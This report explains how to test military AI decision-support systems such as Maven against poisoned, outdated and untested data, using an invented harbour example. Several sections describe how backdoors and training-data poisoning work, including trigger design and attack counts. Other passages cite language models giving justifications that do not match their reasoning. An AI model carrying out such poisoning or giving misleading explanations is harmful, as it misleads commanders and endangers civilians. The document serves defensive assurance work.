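# Checking AI Decision-Support Systems for Military Command: Poisoned Data, Outdated Data and Untested Conditions

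## What military decision-support systems are and how bad data reaches a commander

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives decision-makers findings, predictions or recommendations. It might mark a vehicle on a satellite image, estimate which artillery units will run out of shells first, or offer a commander a ranked list of plans, which soldiers call courses of action. A person makes the decision, although the software may pass the order along once that person has approved it.

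Armed forces had decision-support software decades before machine learning. The older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An engineer can check such a formula by reading it, but can't check a machine-learning model this way because its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data. Whether a commander can rely on the model therefore depends heavily on those data. Someone may have poisoned them (corrupted them on purpose), they may be out of date, or they may lack the terrain, buildings and weather of the place where the force is about to use the system.

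The software's output depends on the user's role. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a soldier in air defence who sees aircraft that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them. An officer who directs artillery for a whole corps gets a list of likely threats, an order of priority and suggested units to engage each one. For a combatant commander, who runs US forces across a region or a global function such as transport, the system might pick out unusual behaviour by an adversary and suggest ways to deter it. In September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most reported uses concerned single battles or the running of a campaign, with few details about strategy, the highest level.

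They also sort the systems by what they do with data: describe, predict or prescribe. Description needs accurate data about the present. Prediction also needs past cases that resemble the future, and prescription needs both, plus some measure of which outcome is better.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is the US Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a US defence department project to sort drone video by computer. By 2019 the military had more than 4 million hours of this footage, far more than analysts could watch.

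Maven now draws on much more than video, including existing intelligence databases, satellite data and public sources such as social media, according to Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), citing a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one map during the US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A user could choose a target from that map, see which friendly unit was best placed to strike it, and receive a course of action with a direction of attack and a munition.

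In late 2024, Maven also gained Claude, a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) made by Anthropic. Commanders could use the two together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and revise the lists from damage reports after an attack. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to take over its role, Klare reports, so a major component can change while the system keeps its name.

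Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's definition of a decision-support system includes two further functions that can affect how bad data reaches a commander: sharing information with other users and exchanging data directly with other military software. The Army's version of Maven, for instance, can send target assignments and fire orders to the system that controls artillery. This removes slow, error-prone manual copying, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice that an entry is wrong.

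The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, but the system then spread quickly. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, 20 people were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003, though this comparison does not cover errors. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Defense News, 2024) reports that a $480 million contract extended Maven in May 2024 to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A senior official gave a figure of 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes another who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the Iran war had begun. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal acquisition programme, and in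 October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. Use has clearly grown, although the user counts come from officials who favour the system and may not all measure the same thing.

Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is about one target every three minutes, though each officer could have spent longer on a target because many staffs work in parallel. At that rate, even a small share of wrong records or labels leads to many bad recommendations.

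Other countries use comparable software. Ukraine has adopted Delta, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to find targets. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports that Israeli forces checked these systems' output extensively before October 2023 and much less afterwards. If the reports are right, human checking decreased because policy changed, and the software did not have to change. Poland has bought Maven itself for all its service branches in a five-year deal worth about $300 million (TechRadar, *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*). The Polish military will hold the data and will presumably have to keep them correct.

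### One recommendation, from image to approval

None of these forces publishes how its system works, so this report uses an invented one for its worked examples. In the coastal example, the system classifies ships and buildings along a contested coast and ranks courses of action for a naval commander. One morning it makes a recommendation about a small harbour.

1. Sensor image: a satellite photographs a grey ship, about 90 metres long with a ramp at the bow, lying beside a large shed.
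2. Trained classifier: an image model chooses among the labels "landing ship", "ferry" and "cargo ship". Its output is "landing ship", with a confidence of 93%.
3. Reference database: the software looks up the shed's coordinates in its store of facts about places and forces. The entry reads "military fuel depot".
4. Language model: it turns the label, the entry and the week's reports into a paragraph. A landing ship is refuelling at a military depot and may sail within hours to put troops ashore.
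5. Ranked options: strike the depot; send a patrol ship to block the harbour mouth; keep watching.
6. Human approval: the commander picks an option, asks for more information or rejects the list.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, outline a similar sequence for a full-scale system, which presents each target with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. They worry that the software has already framed the decision by the time a human formally makes it. In the harbour example, the commander chooses among three responses to a landing ship at a fuel depot, even if the ship is really a ferry and the depot is a fish market.

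### Where each fault enters

Developers use labelled examples, called training data, to set a machine-learning model's internal numbers. They hold back other labelled examples, called test data, to measure how often the finished model gives the right label. The live data that the model receives in use have no labels, so the test score serves as a forecast of its accuracy on them. That forecast is reliable only to the extent that the live data resemble the test data.

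Developers often make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so both sets share the collection's defects. If every photograph dates from 2021, the test does not cover anything that has changed since. If no photograph shows fog, the system is not tested in fog. If somebody has corrupted the labels throughout, the test counts the corrupted answers as correct. A system can score highly despite all of these defects.

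An opponent can poison a system through its training data. With access to the coastal image collection, they might take photographs of landing ships that have a certain pattern painted on the deck and relabel them "ferry". A classifier trained on these images can still label ordinary ships correctly and call a landing ship a ferry only when the pattern is present. Engineers call this planted behaviour a backdoor and the pattern its trigger. Tests without the pattern don't reveal the backdoor, and when it is triggered in use, the operator sees a label and score that look normal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed such hidden behaviour in experiments with advanced models, and that it can survive standard safety measures. They present it as a plausible danger in military use but give no case from the field.

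An attacker can also poison the reference material without access to any model. Changing one database entry from "fish market" to "military fuel depot" corrupts every recommendation that depends on the entry. Sending the system a false radio position during operations is a different attack, because it falsifies the sensor's input without changing the models or the records.

Outdated data can mislead a commander without any enemy interference. Perhaps the shed did hold fuel until three years ago, when the navy left and the town moved its fish market in. The entry was true when an analyst wrote it, and the software retrieves it correctly. Unless the display gives the date, the entry looks the same as one checked yesterday. US Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to an error of this kind. Models can become outdated too. Probasco and colleagues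 recall that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. This loss of accuracy as the world or the incoming data change is called drift. In the harbour, it could happen if a ferry company bought ships that look military.

Conditions that were absent from training and testing reach the system through the live image. The coastal classifier may have been trained and tested only on images from clear summer days, and this morning there is fog. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It would not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a classifier trained on high-resolution images when only low-resolution images are available in combat.

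One would hope for a low confidence score in fog. To see why it may not come, consider how a typical classifier gets its percentages. It computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and converts the scores with a function called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With raw scores of 4.0 for "landing ship", 1.0 for "ferry" and 0.5 for "cargo ship", the first label gets 93%. If every raw score were 3 lower, as if the picture matched all the labels much less well, "landing ship" would still get 93%, because the formula only compares the labels with one another and makes the percentages add up to 100. The system won't flag a picture as unlike anything in its training data unless the designers build a separate check for that. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence, and that tools to detect such failures automatically are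 generally still lacking.

The repair depends on whether the model was wrong or a correct model received wrong facts. If fog or a backdoor made the classifier misclassify a ferry as a landing ship, the model is wrong, and correcting the database will not help. If the database entry for the shed is false, even a flawless classifier and a flawless language model will produce a recommendation to strike a fish market. More training images of ships would not prevent this. Somebody has to correct the entry and then find out what else relied on it.

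The two cases look alike to the commander. The language model writes equally fluent paragraphs from true and false inputs, and may leave out the entry's age or the fog. It can also add its own errors. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave justifications that did not reflect how they had reached an answer, and other research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In the harbour example, the errors make each other more believable, since one would expect to find a landing ship at a military depot. An officer who assumes that the software has already cross-checked its sources has little reason to question them.

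### Why a crisis makes this harder

A drone flight would settle whether the shed sells fish, but it might take two hours. The reason to hurry, a warning that the ship could sail sooner, comes from the same on-screen output that needs checking.

The events that matter are also rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 ships a year pass the coast and 10 of them are landing ships on their way to an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of these, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, will flag about 10 landing ships and 100 harmless ships, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

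Rare events provide little data for training or testing a system. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of past cases of uprisings, compared with orders of magnitude more for weather. A perfect record on a handful of cases is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs in 26% of crises would still get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. Simulated data can fill the gap for missiles and ships, because engineers can model and test their physics. It is a much weaker substitute for data on the choices of a government under threat, because nobody has an accurate model of how those choices are made.

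Armed forces also conceal their most valuable capabilities in peacetime, so these are missing from the data the other side uses to train its systems. An attacker who has planted a backdoor has good reason to save its trigger until it matters most. Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to guessing an opponent's next choice in rock, paper, scissors. An enemy who works out which move the software expects can make a different one.

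## Stating what the system must do and who must approve it

Testers cannot check the statement "the coastal system is reliable", because almost any result is compatible with it. Before anyone inspects data or runs trials, the navy has to replace it with claims that a test could prove false, and decide who accepts the results.

Engineers call the resulting package an assurance case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, but their framework is a non-binding proposal. Their top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim is also too general to test as it stands, but specifying the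 scope, the outcomes and the acceptable level of risk gives smaller claims that testers can check.

### A claim for the coastal classifier

Suppose the navy starts with the image classifier. With invented numbers, one claim might read:

> Version 3.2 of the classifier receives daylight satellite images of ships at least 60 metres long, within 20 km of the coast between the river mouth and the northern cape, in visibility of 5 km or more. Testers have shown, at 95% confidence, that it mislabels at most 1% of the ferries and cargo ships in these images as landing ships. The claim lapses after 90 days, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the satellite or the image processing.

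The task is only to label ships. The claim does not support statements about what a ship will do, because a real landing ship may be on its way to a refit.

The operating envelope is the set of tasks, places and conditions for which the navy has tested and approved the system. It includes the stretch of coast, the ship length, the daylight and the visibility. On the foggy morning in the small harbour, the classifier is outside its envelope, so its label may still be right, but no test supports it. The software can look up coordinates, sun angle and reported visibility, so its designers can make it withhold the label in such cases or mark it as untested.

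The error limit should depend on the consequences of a false alarm. A 1% limit would allow about 100 false alarms a year from the coast's traffic. A navy with enough patrol boats to investigate only 20 needs a limit of 0.2%. It also needs a separate claim about missed landing ships, because a classifier that never labelled any vessel a landing ship would meet the false-alarm limit.

The 95% means that if the true error rate were above 1%, a result this good would turn up in at most one test in twenty. The 93% on the commander's screen is an unrelated figure, the model's own score for one picture. The number of test images needed depends on the error limit. The claim has an expiry date because both the coast and the system can change after the test.

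As evidence, the testers need images from inside the envelope that the developers never used for training. Someone has to confirm the labels from port records or a visit, and the testers have to log each error and the version they tested. The argument that the results will hold for next month's live images must then include reasons to believe that the test images resemble the live ones, that the labels are right, that the installed model is the one they tested, and that nothing relevant has changed since the test. Poisoned labels, a swapped model or a new ferry fleet would each invalidate the argument without changing the test report.

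It is easy to choose test images that don't resemble what the classifier will see in use. Suppose 95% of the test images show the main port, where the classifier mislabels 0.5% of ferries and cargo ships, and 5% show small harbours, where it mislabels 10%. The overall error rate is 0.975%, which meets the claimed limit of 1%, but the rate in small harbours is ten times that limit. The navy could prevent this by requiring the classifier to meet the limit in each type of harbour.

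None of this helps with the fish market, so the reference database needs its own claim, perhaps that an analyst has checked every entry behind a strike option within the past 30 days. The language model needs one about whether it leaves out dates and warnings. The navy also needs a claim about all the steps together, because specialists who each examine one part can all miss the same fault. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks a robot's machinery. Neither group asks whether a doctored sensor input could make the model steer the robot dangerously. A single assurance case gives reviewers a better chance of noticing that nobody has asked.

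### Why software agents weaken the argument

The coastal classifier is fairly easy to test because engineers can freeze it and rerun the same version. Agents, which are programs usually built around a language model, are harder to test. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which sources to search and which tools to use.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched a set of AI agents called Agent Network, with its Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. It announced the launch in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (DOW stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's other name since September 2025). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". They build partly on Palantir's work for Maven. Officials say the agents do not select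 or strike targets on their own, and promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The announcement contains no test results or pass marks. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concern about the agents' power and governance.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what it would take to keep a promise like that. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken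 all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Puts together new sequences of actions as it runs |
| Specifiability | They know what kinds of input the system will receive | Chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay as they were at approval | Can gain tools and further agents afterwards |
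| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Feeds each step into the next, so early differences can grow |
| Stability | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Builds up a memory that alters its behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | Reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Passes free text to other agents, which interpret it |
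| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in in time | Works faster, and less predictably, than one person can easily follow |

In one example, an agent that reassigns units moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type puts both moves under "reassign a unit", tests the harmless one and misses the other.

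Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing its version number, so nothing prompts a new test. For example, an agent in the coastal system might guess on Monday that the shed is military, store the guess, and on Thursday present it to a new watch officer among the observations.

Testers may also learn little about a group of agents from evidence about single agents. Three agents can produce sound plans for supply, strike and reconnaissance that each put the fleet in a different place. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. That was a deliberate attack on models outside any command system, so it shows only that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

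In all these cases, the agent may pass every required trial, but the argument from that evidence to the claim fails because the results don't justify a conclusion about behaviour in the field. This is the paper's central point, and it seems logically right. It is less clear how badly the problem affects any real system. The researchers ran no experiments. They inferred the problem from descriptions of agents and test methods, and a classified programme may have solved some of it. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do day to day. A dozen interviews filled in some of this, but the interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. A programme like Agent Network should be able to answer the questions that the eight assumptions raise, and the paper does not show that it can't.

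Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that an assurance case for agents could try to support. None covers human supervision, which needs experiments with people and a measured baseline of how the agent behaves. They think that public methods cannot support a broad claim that a whole agent system is dependable, but that four narrower kinds of claim may survive:

- A limited role. The navy might trust an agent to suggest reconnaissance flights along one stretch of coast and nothing else. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle. War is harder to describe in advance, since the enemy gets a say in the conditions.
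- Correct steps as well as a correct answer. Testers examine which sources the agent searched, which tools it used and in what order, so a sensible plan that rests on an outdated record counts as a failure.
- Hard rules that separate software enforces. A checker could block any strike option whose database entry nobody has verified in the past 30 days. This works for rules that engineers can state exactly, which excludes "understand what the commander wants".
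- A measured spread between runs. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same version and starting memory, and report how far the results differ.

These claims depend on methods that are still immature. Checking every step, for example, takes a lot of expert time. A second language model can do the grading with less expert time, but Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend an expiry condition and a named owner for anything still unproven.

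The paper does not cover ordinary machine-learning models such as the coastal classifier. It would apply to the coastal system if the navy used an agent instead of the current software to rank courses of action.

### What the rules require and who signs

Approving a system for use is separate from approving a strike it recommends. Richard and colleagues divide the work before fielding into three parts. Testers produce data, evaluators judge the data against stated criteria, and an official decides whether to field the system. That official also weighs need, cost and schedule, and usually works outside the test organisation. In the coastal example, the testers would be responsible for measuring the error rate, and the fielding authority for accepting it. The naval commander, months later, is responsible for choosing among the ranked options.

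Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explain that the US defence department sets out its requirements in instructions and manuals, and gives advice on how to meet them in guidebooks.

The main binding texts are the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), both in force since 9 December 2024. They govern operational testing, in which testers use a system under realistic conditions. The manual assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, the instruction applies to every part of the department, including combatant commands, and to systems bought outside the standard acquisition process. This scope matters for software like Maven, which spread widely before it became a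 formal programme.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on the tests engineers run while building a system. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no newer text on testing AI up to April 2026.

Two changes in 2026 are closely related to this subject. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported new rules in March on testing systems against cyberattack. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical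 functions. If an AI wrote the code for the coastal system's map display, the instruction would cover that code, but it would not specify how often the classifier may mistake a ferry for a landing ship.

Decision-support systems also fall outside the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend more money for testing in the meantime.

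The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which include real-time monitoring, come from a 2021 memo and have less force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of 10 military AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO's review director said the department has signalled that people should implement the tenets, but that this is different from a department instruction. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, a project with no plan for monitoring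 cannot support a claim with an expiry date, because nobody will know whether the claim has failed.

Allied forces have their own rules, among them JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. Joint operations make it harder to determine who must approve a system. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which each country's agents report to a shared system, and each country has its own rules of engagement, secrecy classifications and chain of approval. When another country connects, the approved list of components is immediately out of date, and who exchanges information with whom may change without any national authority agreeing to it. A NATO commander could then read a recommendation even though no single official has approved the whole chain that produced it.

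### Speed and the capacity to test

Even the binding American rules can be waived. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. On its face, this power covers the test manuals, except where they repeat statutory requirements.

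The argument for moving fast is that if one side tests a model for a year and its opponent doesn't, the first side fights with software a year older. The strategy therefore calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and for officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also proposes finding faults in a different way, by giving operators the software, collecting their feedback within days and sending out corrections. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that barriers in testing and other areas are "now treated as operational risks".

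The complaint about the old process has some merit. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an audit that compared Pentagon weapons testing with that of leading companies. The companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and ask users for feedback throughout, but most Pentagon policies did not require this. GAO made 13 recommendations; the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. These changes would make testing faster, but they require testers to carry them out.

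Operator feedback is valuable for catching obvious faults. If the map freezes or a ship appears on land, someone will report it the same day. Nobody reports a false database entry or a backdoor this way, because the output looks normal. Independent testers have to look for those errors, so a force that cuts test staff and reviews to save time loses the means of finding them and of knowing whether the faster process works.

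In May 2025 the Pentagon reorganised its operational test office, less than six months after the office issued the AI test manual. In *After DOT&E*, Jones describes the reform as an effort to reduce bureaucratic friction and focus on the office's core statutory mission. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has slowed the discovery of faults in AI systems, because undiscovered faults leave no public record.

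Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the systems that now get through. On 1 May it went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it. They add that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators who keep running into unexplained failures stop using the system.

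The push for speed has also made uneven progress. The January strategy called for first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed that deadline in July and has not said how the projects stand. The launch of Agent Network, one of the seven, was announced two weeks before the deadline.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for basic testing tools. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry for software that can test any supplier's model against the needs of a mission. The software should simulate failing networks, attack the model with hostile prompts, and compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) gives the project's name as Mystic Depot and the deadline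 for proposals as 24 March. The order to field new models within 30 days therefore came at least two months before the Pentagon could have chosen a supplier for the testing software.

The division that helps projects apply the responsible AI tenets is also short of staff, having filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. *GAO* (2026) reports that officials did not expect to fill the rest during a restructuring, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The division's staff advise projects and do not test systems, so these figures don't directly measure test capacity, but they suggest that a project team with a question about monitoring may wait a while for an answer.

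An assurance case can reduce the conflict between speed and testing but not remove it. Suppose a supplier releases a new language model and the navy wants it in the coastal system within 30 days. The claims about the image classifier and the database still stand if those parts haven't changed. The claims about the written summaries, the ranked options and how the steps work together lapse. Testers who know this beforehand can keep the right test cases ready and skip the rest. Kapusta and colleagues expect most of the time savings from their framework to come from clear and consistent requirements of this kind. If the tests are still unfinished on day 30, the fielding authority has to choose between keeping the older model and approving the new one before its errors have been measured.

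## Checking the data for poisoning

The navy's argument for its coastal classifier depends on nobody having tampered with the data behind it. Testers check this before they measure any error rate, because an attacker who corrupted the training labels may have corrupted the test labels too. They start by listing who could have altered which data.

### Who could change which data

| Data | Who could alter them | Possible effect on the coastal system |
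|---|---|---|
| Public web text, from which language models learn | Anyone who can publish or comment on a web page | Slanted or broken summaries on certain subjects |
| Purchased satellite images | The seller's staff, or an intruder in the seller's network | Ships missing from pictures, or added to them |
| Labels from a contractor | One labeller, or someone using that labeller's account | Landing ships recorded as ferries |
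| Allied feeds | An insider or intruder in the ally's systems | Reports that the navy can't trace back to a sensor |
| Documents that the language model retrieves | Anyone who can write to the sites or folders it searches | A false statement about the shed in this morning's summary |

An opponent can also corrupt data without touching a computer, by staging encounters for the navy's sensors to record.

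Attackers have similar routes into real systems. Maven's sources include commercial data brokers, according to the Brennan Center. The Pentagon also gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and ExecutiveGov points out that such models learn partly from public text. A force that has never collected web pages itself can therefore still depend on text that strangers put online. The U.S. Army's *The Calculus of Caution* makes the general point to programme managers that data from many separate sources give an attacker more ways in.

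The navy could close several of these routes by using only its own sensors, but it would lose a lot of information. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force general who worked in intelligence, gives an example in SC Media's *'The Flip'*. After an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014, she used a Twitter feed to identify the vehicle and the intersection and to get early casualty estimates while official channels still had no information.

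Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe the same trade-off, in which a decision-support system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data. They expect adversaries to attack the data, along with the networks, data centres and undersea cables that the systems need. They also report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such a mistake can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could try to cause one by poisoning the data.

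The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data of adversaries' AI systems. A navy should assume that its opponents have considered doing the same, although such proposals are not evidence of how often anyone has carried out these attacks.

The damage can spread beyond the intended target. Civilian and military users share and reuse datasets, as the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* notes, so interference can reach civilian infrastructure and humanitarian work. Bresnick and Probasco list economic losses and escalation as other possible results. If somebody edits a commercial shipping register to fool the coastal system, port inspectors and insurers also read the false entry. They may notice it before the navy does, so the navy has good reason to arrange to receive their corrections.

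### General damage and targeted damage

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. If an attacker swaps labels at random, the coastal classifier becomes less accurate on ferries, cargo ships and landing ships alike. ExecutiveGov cites a report of research in which poisoning 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11%. The figure is third-hand and will vary with the model, but a drop of that size would show up in any test with trustworthy labels.

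Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers in one kind of case and leaves its other answers unchanged. One version is a backdoor, which needs a trigger. An attacker can also poison the data without a trigger, for instance by relabelling every landing ship photographed at one harbour. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

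Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting targeted poisoning. If landing ships with the painted pattern make up 1 in 10,000 test images and the classifier gets every one wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in a classifier of small everyday pictures by adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 that carried one label. The classifier still got 92–93% of ordinary test pictures right, the same as one trained on clean data. When the trigger was present, it gave the attacker's label about 90% of the time.

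A test set with the same poison as the training data can even make a corrupted model look better than a clean one. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, compared models that write summaries of computer code. On a poisoned test set, the clean model's summaries scored 17.69 for quality, while those from models trained on data with 10% poison scored about 26. A developer who chose the highest-scoring model would have chosen one with a backdoor. The navy therefore needs some test images whose labels come from people and records that had no part in making the training set.

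### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their training data is a great deal of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents trained the model to write gibberish after a particular phrase, a harmless behaviour that the team could measure without further training. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller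 sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are hard to predict. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

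The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The experiment tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so it does not establish ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made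 a model switch from English to German.

The navy is more likely to buy a language model and fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) than to build one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, using an 8-billion-parameter model and between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though the team say nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

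An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic thinks this access is the main obstacle, more than the number of documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments that outsiders add to web pages would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments. The software that extracts text kept 72% of the simulated comments, and the usual language and quality filters then passed 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13% of all pages. That share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067%).

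Those filters treated malicious comments much like ordinary ones, so a supplier who says that it filters its data for quality has not shown a buyer that it removes poison. Graf and colleagues trained small models on poisoned text, and the models came to favour one company over a rival. Somewhat reassuringly, later instruction training on clean data removed most of the effect. About 40% of the shift remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million.

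### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

The first check is to find out where each item came from and whether it has changed since. For one picture of a ferry, the provenance record might show that a satellite company took it on 3 May, the navy received it on 4 May, labeller 14 marked it "ferry" on 9 May, and an engineer cropped it on 16 May.

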